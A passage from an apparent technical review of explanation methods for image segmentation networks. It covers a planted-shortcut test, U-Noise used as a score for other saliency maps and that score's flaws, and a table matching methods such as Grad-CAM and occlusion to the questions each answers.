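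Hoyer and colleagues report that their masks detected and located the planted shortcut better than maps from plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. Of the comparisons here, this design comes closest to testing whether a segmentation map is right, because it doesn't depend on human expectations. The test didn't include Grad-CAM or occlusion, but researchers could add both.

#### Using U-Noise to judge other maps

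In *Trainable Noise Model as an Explainable Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Method*, Shreim, Gizzini and Ghandour (2023) used U-Noise to score other methods' saliency maps instead of comparing its own maps with theirs. They multiplied an image by a saliency map, which darkens the parts the map ranks low, then passed the result to a trained U-Noise generator and averaged the noise levels in its output. They treated a low average as a sign of a good map, reasoning that a good map keeps important pixels and the generator gives those little noise.

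One study used satellite images of buildings to compare Seg-Grad-CAM, its variant Seg-Grad-CAM++, and Seg-Sobol, which hides random parts of the image. Seg-Grad-CAM++ had the lowest average noise, followed by Seg-Sobol and then Seg-Grad-CAM. With a threshold of 0.1 applied to the noise, Seg-Grad-CAM ranked first instead of last.

The score can also penalize precise maps, which is a more basic problem than its sensitivity to the threshold. A precise map leaves most of the image black. If the generator gives black areas a lot of noise, as it should when they are unimportant, the average rises and the map scores badly. A map that marks the whole image as important leaves it unchanged and avoids this penalty. The generator was also not trained on images darkened this way, so its output for them may mean little.

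This test doesn't run the explained model, so a low score shows only how another network responds to the map. Any error in the noise generator also becomes an error in the ranking. The retention curve avoids both problems because it doesn't use an intermediate network.

### Choosing a method

The right method depends on what the user wants to know and whether they can train another network.

| Question | Method | Main check |
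|---|---|---|
| Roughly where is the evidence for this class? | Grad-CAM | Cover the marked area and run the model again |
| Does the output change if this patch is missing? | Occlusion | Use a second fill, and cover similar patches together |
| How little of this image is enough? | A mask optimised for the image | Try other seeds and compare with random patches |
| Which parts of each scan in a large series can take noise? | A trained generator such as U-Noise's | Train several generators and test for leakage |
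| Which surroundings affect the label of this region? | Grid saliency with the object visible | Remove the marked context |
| Which image features support the label in one part of an organ? | Seg-XRes-CAM | Hide the rest and measure Dice in that part |
| Can a new classifier work from a visible selection of pixels? | SANM | Compare its predictions with and without the mask |

For a single puzzling segmentation, a Grad-CAM map for the region is a sensible start because it takes a fraction of a second. Covering the marked area then tests whether the segmentation depends on it. If the segmentation doesn't change, the map may be wrong or the model may be using other evidence, and an optimised mask can help to find out which. If the mask keeps a different area, covering both areas shows whether either one was enough on its own.
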